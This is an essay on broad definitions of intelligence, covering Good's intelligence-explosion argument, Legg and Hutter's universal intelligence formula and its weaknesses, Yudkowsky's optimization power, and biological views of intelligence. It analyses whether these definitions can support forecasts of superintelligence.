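# Broad definitions of intelligence and what they can support in arguments about superintelligence

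## What a definition of intelligence has to do in the argument for superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo people at almost every kind of mental work. The usual argument for expecting it is that once machines are good enough at designing machines, each generation will design a better one, at a rising pace, until they far surpass humans. Writers call this predicted process an intelligence explosion.

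The argument for superintelligence treats intelligence as something that people have, that machines can have, and that can increase. Many writers who accept the argument also adopt a broad definition of intelligence, one meant to apply to any kind of system, whatever its material, such as an octopus, a chess program, a stock market or, in some versions, matter itself. Whether such a definition supports the argument depends on what the argument needs "intelligence" to mean.

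### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning, but a paragraph near the start contains the best-known version of the argument. Separated into steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
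2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

In step 1, "intellectual" refers to a list of activities, and "ultraintelligent" means better than every human at all of them. The definition doesn't refer to any inner quality. Step 2 is a claim about what belongs on the list. A critic could dispute part of it, because designing a machine takes thought, but getting a new one to work also takes materials, workshops and failed trials.

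In step 3, "better" has to mean better at the activities on the list, including machine design, and not just cheaper or quieter. Otherwise the series of improved machines stops after the first. Good also leaves a small gap here, because a machine that surpasses people at design may not be able to design one better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills the gap by remarking that if people designed the first such machine, then a machine that surpasses people at design could design a better one.

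By step 4 the adjective has become a noun, "intelligence," which names a quantity that people and machines both have and that can increase rapidly. Steps 1 to 3 did not need such a quantity. A machine that beats everyone at every activity is ahead however the scores are added up, so the comparison needs no common scale. But saying that intelligence grows explosively requires a measure of it. In Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the explosive development is in science, and a note defines "explosive" as far faster than any science has ever moved. That is a claim about discoveries per year, which one could at least try to count. The 1965 version moves the explosion from science to intelligence without giving a way to measure it.

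Good's argument also assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. He guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary intellectual attainments, then "it seems fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. In the 1962 paper, he described more stages. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the "latent intelligence" of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it. These are all conjectures about the world, and none of them could have been derived from a definition of intelligence.

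### Bostrom's definition

"Superintelligence" has since replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine", largely through the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". An earlier definition, in Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), compared the system with the best human brains and named some of the fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It did not specify what the system runs on or whether it is conscious.

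The 2014 wording is a little weaker than Good's, since "virtually all" allows a few domains in which people keep their lead. Machine design can't be one of them if the definition is to work in Good's argument. The phrase "cognitive performance" also combines two ideas that don't always go together. "Performance" refers to results, and "cognitive" limits these to results that come from thinking.

### Three things the word may name

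Some people use "intelligence" to mean *goal-achieving ability*, which is how well a system brings about the outcomes it aims at by any means, including tools and resources. The best-known broad definition, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is of this kind. Others mean *cognitive abilities*, the mental or computational abilities, such as reasoning, memory and planning, that are one cause of goal-achieving ability. Sometimes the word means only performance on tests. According to Lancaster University, the historian of psychology Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what an intelligence test measures.

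Suppose a shipwreck leaves a brilliant surgeon on an uninhabited island with one other survivor, whose appendix then bursts. The surgeon's cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory and planning, are the same as the week before, and so is the score they would get on an intelligence test. But without a scalpel, anaesthetic or antibiotics, the surgeon has almost no ability to achieve the particular goal of saving the patient. The patient will probably die, whereas a mediocre surgeon in an ordinary hospital would very likely have saved them.

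Circumstances can also reduce what a mind achieves without making it less capable. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines engineers building an AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI does much less interesting work than von Neumann did, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries.

Test scores can also diverge from cognitive abilities, as Good had noticed in chess. A program could sometimes beat a grandmaster by using a memorised opening trap, which would be "a hollow victory". Good proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game. This gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless without changing the game's general principles.

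What Good's argument proves depends on which of these it is about. Steps 1 and 2 concern intellectual activities, which are closest to cognitive abilities. The consequences that make people care about the argument, such as machines transforming medicine or taking power, concern goal-achieving ability. A causal claim has to link the two. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) offers one, that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. Historians or economists could dispute this claim, but it is substantial only if "brain power" means cognitive abilities. If it meant goal-achieving ability, the claim would amount to saying that humanity achieves a great deal because it is able to.

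### What a definition settles

A definition of intelligence determines what counts as intelligent, and it may also determine what counts as more intelligent. People who agree on the definition can still have quite different views on how fast intelligence grows, what makes it grow and what effects it has.

Müller and Bostrom's survey of four groups of AI specialists, conducted in 2012 and 2013 for another purpose, illustrates how people can share the same definitions and still get no help from them in forecasting superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom doubted that it was clear what intelligence is, or that it could be compared along a single dimension, so they asked about a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that, within 30 years of such a machine, there would be machine intelligence that greatly surpassed every human in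 most professions. The median answer was 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among the hundred most-cited AI authors. Only 29 of that hundred replied, so the exact gap means little.

Yudkowsky makes the same separation with a borrowed quantity, *k*, which in a nuclear reactor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below one, the reaction dies away. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky asks what the corresponding return would be when a mind puts its thinking into improving its own thinking, and describes three possibilities:

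- In the "intelligence fizzle", an amount of thinking *w* buys an improvement of only log(*w*), and reinvesting that gives log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive figures are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so almost nothing comes of reinvesting.
- In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one, and AI speeds up growth gradually, much as past inventions have fed the world economy.
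- In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above one, because an AI can spend its gains on faster hardware and better algorithms for itself, which human inventors could never do with their own brains.

The definition of intelligence is the same in all three cases. Physicists could not have derived the figure 1.0006 from the definition of a neutron, and *k* for minds, if there is such a number, also has to be estimated from evidence. Yudkowsky thinks the evidence favours an intelligence explosion, and he says a definition cannot settle the question: "Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality."

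Yudkowsky aims that sentence at sceptics. One definition he criticises says that a program improves itself only if, in isolation, it raises its own Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time, but that rules out an intelligence explosion only if a machine needs faster growth of this kind to do impressive things in the world, and he thinks it plainly does not. The same objection applies to an optimist who defines intelligence so that it has been rising since the Big Bang, since this shows no more about next year's machines than the sceptic's proof does.

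Some arguments need only a loose definition. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doesn't define the term exactly, on the ground that the paper's arguments don't depend on an exact definition. In its simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The calculation includes no measure of intelligence. It relies on the assumption that a superintelligence would deliver medicine good enough to hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, which is again a claim about effects.

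### Measuring, and changing the subject

An operational definition can make a vague word more precise by defining a thing by how it is measured. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length is the result of laying a metre stick end to end. Psychologists eagerly adopted the idea. In experiments with rats, Edward Tolman treated hunger as the time since the last feeding, a crude measure that lets two laboratories agree on how hungry a rat is.

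The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes several difficulties, all of which bear on intelligence. If the test defines the concept, then the test is valid by convention, and nobody can ask whether it measures the right thing. Boring's definition has this defect. A measure also doesn't automatically work beyond the range for which it was devised. Bridgman's laboratory produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge failed, so he had to invent new ones as he went. He also warned that attaching numbers to a thing makes its scale seem endless. An intelligence test has a top score, so if a machine gets every question right, we learn that the test is too easy for it, but not how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

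Loose words can also lead to equivocation, which is using one word in two senses within an argument so that the conclusion does not follow. Texas State University's *Equivocation* gives a standard example: laws imply lawgivers; there are laws in nature; therefore nature has a lawgiver. The argument fails because "law" means legislation in the first premise and a regularity in the second. An argument about intelligence can fail in the same way: intelligence is what allows people to design computers; a market is intelligent, since it moves goods to where buyers want them; therefore a market could design a computer. The first premise is about cognitive abilities, and the second is about achieving outcomes by any means.

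Good comes close to a slip of this kind at one point. He responds to the worry that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement by saying that it could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". New memory and processors may well help the machine reason better. A telescope or a factory would let it do more without changing how well it reasons. Only the first sort of equipment clearly makes it a better designer, and a definition that counts every gain in goal-achieving ability as a gain in intelligence would not distinguish between the two.

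A carelessly broad definition of intelligence can seriously weaken Good's argument. When an atom sheds energy, an electron in it ends in the lowest state available, from many different starting states. If achieving a goal means reaching one outcome from many starting points, then the electron achieves a goal and is, to some small degree, intelligent. Step 2 of Good's argument works because an ultraintelligent machine excels, by definition, at a range of activities that includes machine design. But an electron in its lowest state has no lower state to move to, and if "intelligent" covers electrons, being intelligent no longer implies being able to design anything.

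## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

A definition of intelligence can be broad and still exclude an electron. The best-developed broad definitions define intelligence by what it achieves, and some include a formula for how much a given system achieves.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought that people, many animals and some machines have it, in varying kinds and degrees. The physicist Max Tegmark defines it as the "ability to accomplish complex goals", according to sive.rs' notes on *Life 3.0*, his book on the future of AI. Narrow intelligence covers a small set of goals, such as driving a car, and general intelligence covers virtually any goal, including learning. For Tegmark, a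 system has a goal if its behaviour is easier to explain by the behaviour's effects than by its causes. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton similarly ties having a goal to what an observer finds useful.

McCarthy's definition covers only the "computational" part of the ability to achieve goals, so the shipwrecked surgeon, who has lost only equipment, is as intelligent as before. Tegmark's definition, read literally, implies that losing the scalpel made the surgeon less intelligent. The drawback of McCarthy's narrower wording, which he admitted, is that nobody could yet say in general "what kinds of computational procedures we want to call intelligent".

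The main reason to define intelligence by its results is that lists of mental abilities come from studying people and suit other minds badly. McCarthy points out that the number of digits a child can repeat back correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities, yet the task is trivial for even a very limited computer. Tests can also underrate a capable animal. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relied on sight could miss a rat's abilities. Results offer a common basis for comparing a rat, a child and a computer, as long as one can say which results matter. The number of offspring, for example, is a poor measure because it might rank bacteria as the most intelligent life on Earth.

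### From 71 definitions to one

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter started from other people's definitions of intelligence, and collected 71 of them in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky counts 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, and dismisses the first two groups as "mere black boxes containing human parts".

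Legg and Hutter picked ten definitions by psychologists that seemed to share a perspective, including one by Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most mention success, adjustment or profit, which implies a goal, though they don't specify what it is. They also stress learning and new situations, which implies that the individual can't know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter combined these features and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts.

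A rival tradition defines intelligence by listing abilities. Fifty-two experts signed a statement that intelligence involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter don't reject this list, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and allow that other abilities, including some that no human has, could produce the same effect. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and leave the cognitive abilities behind it unspecified.

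The definitions also disagreed about learning. One psychologist defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", which would make a young child very intelligent, while a definition based on what someone can do now would rate the same child poorly. Legg and Hutter address this by scoring an agent over the whole time it spends in an environment, so learning quickly raises its score much more than eventually succeeding by trying everything.

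### The formula

Legg and Hutter express their definition mathematically by describing every task as a repeated exchange between an agent and an environment. In each round, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In their example, the agent is a player who guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and who keeps the coins if the guess is right. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess one every time. If they are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The environment also sets the goal, since it determines what earns a reward.

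The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The letter π stands for the agent's policy. For every possible history of actions, observations and rewards, the policy gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action. Two machines that work quite differently inside have the same policy, and so the same score, if they respond identically to every history.

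V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect to collect in environment μ. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second only 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a deadline for every agent, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then sets its own balance between early and late rewards, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

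The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, including those with random events. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

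Legg and Hutter based these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they implicitly reward people for preferring the simpler rule. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents for the same preference, though only on average, because a sensible guess can still turn out badly in a particular case.

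A toy case with two agents and three environments shows how the sum works. One is a specialist that does very well in environment A and poorly elsewhere. The other is a generalist that gets half the available reward in each environment.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

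The specialist scores 0.45 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.4875. The generalist scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375. This may seem odd for a measure of general ability, but the specialist scores higher because its speciality happens to be the simplest environment, which carries more weight than the other two combined.

Real specialists usually have more complicated specialities. Legg and Hutter consider Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in other environments. A very basic learning program would outscore it. This program keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. 90% of the time it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. It plays chess very badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments.

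Better learners score higher still. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then earn sixteen times as much on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward climbs only by accident, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses to climb. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would score, but suggest that some learning algorithms might do well compared with people, because so much of the human brain is specialised for handling data from human senses.

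### Which environments count as simple

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Another machine could run the same programs through a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any K. This extra length hardly matters when K measures the complexity of a long string. But K is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, where each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a few bits can change the result a great deal.

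Suppose a second reference machine reverses the weights in the toy case, so that A counts for 1/8, B for 1/4 and C for 1/2. The specialist now scores 0.1125 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.1875, and the generalist still scores 0.4375. Changing the program lengths of A and C by only two bits each has reversed the ranking, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem and suggested using only very simple reference machines. They expected that switching between these would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that with an unlucky choice of reference machine, AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

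Their proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. This environment is easy to program, and one can construct a second reference machine that gives it a weight of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for everything else. Under that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The second machine is still allowed, because it gives every environment some weight.

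A similar construction can raise the score of any agent that a computer could run. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, which could be to do nothing, and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. If this environment has nearly all the weight, almost no other policy scores higher than the chosen one.

One can't avoid the weights by looking for an agent that does better in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter proved that this comparison never works, because for any policy and any given rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. Good's argument relied on a comparison of this kind, which needs a limited list of activities. He had such a list, but a definition covering every possible environment can't supply one.

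Leike and Hutter accept the objection that a machine rigged to reward idleness is unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One attempt tried to derive a probability for each machine from the lengths of the translators between machines, but the equations had no solution. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, which would limit how much bias anyone could build in. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude much, since running a program from the original machine on the rigged one can take as few as 10 extra bits for a rigged score within 0.001 of the maximum.

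These results weaken the formula more than the verbal definition it came from. Intelligence can still be defined as success across many environments, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's effort to relate the two. But someone has to decide which environments matter and how much. For forecasting what machines will do, the natural choice is environments like the ones they will meet, such as laboratories and markets. That choice depends on facts about the world, and it means giving up on a measure that is independent of human interests.

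### A quantity that no one can calculate

A second difficulty with K is that no program can compute it for every string. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to tell whether some of those will ever finish running. So nobody can calculate an exact value of Υ for a person or a computer.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. In mathematics, a random sequence has no regularities of any kind, and nobody can check for every possible regularity. Statisticians run many tests and accept that they may have missed something. If they instead defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would be random by definition.

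This is a fair reply to anyone who says that an uncomputable quantity is meaningless, but it means that the number itself can't appear in a forecast. Legg and Hutter proposed estimating it by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and replacing K with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to build a test of letter sequences, such as "a, d, g, j, …" (the answer is m), and had tried it on people with plausible results. But an agent's actions can affect what it sees later, and completing sequences doesn't test how well it handles that. A good score is therefore evidence about only part of what Υ is meant to cover.

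### Success without understanding

The philosopher Ned Block objected to any definition based on behaviour by imagining a machine that passes a conversation test using an enormous table of prepared answers. The machine would behave intelligently while seemingly having no intelligence. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds across a wide range of environments. They respond in the same way to questions about understanding and consciousness. They argue that if these affect performance, the formula already reflects it, and if not, they have no bearing on how powerful the machine is.

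Under Leike and Hutter's version of the formula, a lookup table like Block's machine can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Later rewards count for less and less, so the table only needs to list AIXI's actions for enough of the early steps, and any behaviour can follow. But it would have to cover every possible history up to that point, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With only ten possible observations per step and a single action for each history, a hundred steps already require 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

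I think Legg and Hutter are right if the question is what a machine could do to the world. People would have the same reasons to fear or welcome the giant table as they would a mind with the same policy. But what happens inside the machine matters a great deal to whether anyone could build it, because only a method that avoids listing every case will fit on a real computer.

### Optimization power

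Yudkowsky approached the same idea from the outcome instead of the environment. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) asks how small a target a system has hit. One ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, counts those at least as good as the outcome it reached, and divides by the total. Optimization power is the logarithm, to base two, of the reciprocal of that fraction:

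optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

For example, ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. If a robot reaches the setting it ranks highest, it has hit a target of one in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If it reaches the setting it ranks fourth, four settings are at least as good, and 4 in 1,024 is 8 bits. If it only reaches the top half, that is 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the target.

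The number depends on the baseline, an unintelligent process with which the system is compared. Here that process picks a setting at random. If the switches would instead have landed in the robot's favourite setting half the time anyway, reaching it counts as only 1 bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the baseline explicit by assuming a default probability for each outcome, which may be its probability if nobody acts or if the system takes some standard action.

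The number also depends on knowing what the system wants. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so one could credit a mind with 30 bits by supposing that it wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky guards against this by asking whether attributing preferences helps with prediction. A description of what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of later observations by more than its own length. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough to predict its flips, and adding that the coin wants to land heads only makes the description longer.

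Bits measure how unlikely a success is, which isn't always how impressive it is. Suppose a system's goal is to print an exact string of ten million alternating ones and zeros. Compared with picking a string of that length at random, printing it scores ten million bits, though a beginner could write the program in a minute. Yudkowsky accepts that improbability and impressiveness can differ. A person who sees how easy the program is gives no more credit for all its output than for writing the program, and he thinks that measuring impressiveness in this sense requires a good deal of information about how humans search for solutions.

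### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds two requirements to optimization power. The optimization must be efficient, and it must be cross-domain, meaning that the system can optimize in many fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

The definition includes "efficient" to distinguish intelligence from wealth. In a comment on Yudkowsky's first post, the economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Luke Muehlhauser's *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011) gives an example. If Bill Gates gave someone ten billion dollars, the recipient could achieve far more goals in far more situations, but few people would call them more intelligent. Muehlhauser, who later used the same definition with Anna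 Salamon, therefore divides optimization power by the resources used. The recipient achieves more but also spends more, so the gift needn't raise the quotient. Yudkowsky's *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) offers a second option, dividing by the optimization already put into the system. Some of the credit for a chess computer's wins would then go to its programmers.

Dividing optimization power by the resources used is harder than it looks. Suppose a machine tries outcomes at random and keeps the best one. About a thousand tries will get it 10 bits, and about a million will get it 20. The longer search uses a thousand times the resources for twice the optimization power, so the quotient falls to a five-hundredth of its earlier value, even though the machine's method is the same. The comparison works better if one fixes the target and asks which system reaches it with fewer resources.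 Even then, one has to decide how to add up time, electricity and money, and the answer may depend on what else the system could have done with them.

Legg and Hutter reject the division. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They regard efficiency as an important aim of AI research but leave it out of the definition, except for efficiency in learning from data, which their formula rewards.

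The two sides measure different things. A data centre that outperforms every scientist alive might use so much electricity that its quotient is lower than theirs, but it would still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Undivided ability is the relevant measure for predicting a machine's effects. The quotient is more useful for telling whether engineers have found a better method or only bought more computers.

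### Whether money belongs to the agent

Another reply to the gift objection needs no division. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, a post on an online forum, raises the same objection against Legg and Hutter, using a billion dollars as the example. A commenter answered that the money is part of one environment, not part of the agent. In the formula, an agent is only a policy, a way of choosing actions, and it brings nothing else into each environment. A billion dollars would be useless in the coin game, and most computable environments contain no dollars. Receiving a fortune puts an agent in a more favourable state of one environment but does not change its score.

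The post's author wasn't fully satisfied. Legg and Hutter's sentence refers to "a wide range" of environments, not all of them, and a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when each American president was born is useful in far fewer situations, yet people usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. The author added that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person as much as reasoning does, since all three depend on the body. The commenter replied that an algorithm can have social skills built into it, but that it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically strong.

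The reply works for the formula but not for the informal wording alone, because the phrase "ability to achieve goals" doesn't separate an agent from its possessions. The formula separates them by treating the agent as a policy, which brings it much closer to McCarthy's "computational part" than the informal wording suggests. It also separates the two kinds of equipment that Good's machine might acquire, since extra memory can change the machine's policy, while a telescope changes only what the machine can observe in one environment.

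The post suggests another way to distinguish intelligence from resources such as money and strength, which mainly help an agent carry out its plans. Intelligence would cover whatever also helps the agent choose them. For example, a billion dollars lets someone pursue a bad plan faster, while better reasoning may show them that the plan is bad.

### Prediction and steering

In the most recent version of the approach, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) count anything as intelligent if it does the work of intelligence, which they divide into predicting what will happen and steering towards particular outcomes. Their *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and the muscles of a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but they are all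 engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares add that readers may define intelligence differently elsewhere.

The stock market is their example of prediction. Today's share price is a good guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. Warren Buffett made twelve billion dollars in six years from an investment in Bank of America, but that was a single company, and hardly anyone knows better than the market about most share prices. Their example of steering is the chess program Stockfish, which brings the game to a position where it has checkmated its human opponent, however cleverly the human plays. Neither the market nor Stockfish resembles a brain, but each is better than any individual person in its own domain.

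Both domains are narrow, and Legg and Hutter would give Stockfish a very low score for the same reason they would give Deep Blue one. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, intelligent systems can be more or less broad. Their definition therefore covers more systems, and we can infer less about what else a system can do from the fact that it is intelligent.

Predictions can be scored objectively by checking them against what happens, but the scoring rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky and a 20% chance of a grey one. If the reward equals the probability given to the right answer, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be 100% sure of blue earns 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards overconfidence.

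Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. With natural logarithms, the honest forecast averages about −0.50, where higher is better. Claiming 90% averages −0.54, and claiming 99% averages −0.93. Anyone who claims 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Other rules also give honest forecasts the best average score, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that only the logarithm gives the same total however one divides up the questions. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to a blue sky, and 0.5 to dry ground if the sky is blue, has given 0.4 to the combination, and the logarithm of 0.4 is the sum of the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5.

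Good predictors with the same information tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict. Two excellent predictors of the sky's colour will both expect blue, grey or black. Good steerers don't converge in this way because their goals can differ. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, while each tries to bring about what the other is trying to prevent. To judge whether someone ordered the right pizza, one has to know which toppings they like.

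Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, an agent that pursues its preferences without waste behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which assigns a number to how much it wants each outcome. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but the theorem doesn't favour one utility function over another. The fox in Aesop's fable confuses how likely it is to get the grapes with how much it wants them. It decides that the grapes are sour because it can't reach them, so if a rabbit later offered to fetch them for a pittance, the fox would refuse a good bargain.

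We can still measure how skillfully a system pursues its goals once we know what they are. Optimization power does this using the system's own preferences. Skill can be separated from goals, much as a driving instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will go. This distinction matters most in training. More data and computing power may automatically correct an AI's mistaken predictions, because accurate predictions score better. They don't correct unintended goals in the same way, and there is no simple score for how closely an AI's goals match those of its designers.

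Engineers also cannot avoid the problem by building a machine that only predicts, because even deciding what to think about next involves a small amount of steering. To forecast how some part of the physical world behaves, a machine may also need to design an experiment, discover halfway through that the magnets are too weak, and obtain stronger ones.

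## Intelligence as something found throughout nature

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that could cover a rat, a child and a computer. Some biologists want one that also covers much simpler systems. They regard breadth as a merit because they think intelligence is a continuum from people through worms to single cells, and perhaps below them. In their view, a definition tied to brains would miss most intelligence. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how bodies grow and repair themselves, has defended this position in a long series of papers.

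### The same goal by different means

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, start from a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James: "Intelligence is a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it." A thirsty person can get water by opening a fridge, asking a waiter or drinking from a river. If the usual ways fail, as on a desert island, the person might find a new one, such as lighting a fire to attract a ship. A system with only one goal can satisfy this definition, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula measures success across many environments, each with its own goal.

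Levin likes the definition partly because it doesn't mention brains, language or people. Pezzulo and Levin also use embryology to argue that science needs models of how mental abilities scale up. They reason that every person starts as an egg cell, which looks like a subject for chemistry and physics, and that there is no step in development at which the chemicals suddenly acquire a mind.

Gradual development shows that any dividing line will be somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't show that an egg cell has any intelligence. Children learn to read gradually too, and it doesn't follow that a newborn can read a little. For claims like the one about the egg cell, Levin relies on experiments.

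One example involves planarians, flatworms that can regrow a missing head. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin describe how Emmons-Bell and colleagues kept planarians in water containing barium chloride. Barium blocks potassium channels, pores that cells use to control their voltage. Within 72 hours, about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. A bud of new tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had normal-looking heads that tolerated barium. The tolerance disappeared after 30 days in fresh water, so it wasn't a permanent genetic change. A second exposure then destroyed the head within 24 hours.

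The new heads differed from ordinary ones in the activity of about 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences, or just under 2%. One newly active gene makes an ion channel called TRPMα, and blocking channels of this type removed the tolerance. In James's terms, the goal is a working head, and the new means is a different set of channels. The worm loses its brain early on, so the rest of its body must do much of the adapting.

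Pezzulo and Levin stress that planarians have never encountered barium in their history, and that the cells changed "just a handful" of genes out of tens of thousands. The number was about 2,700, which is more than a handful, though many of those changes may be side effects. Planarians could also have evolved a general response to disturbed voltages without encountering barium, in which case the worm is applying an old solution rather than finding a new one.

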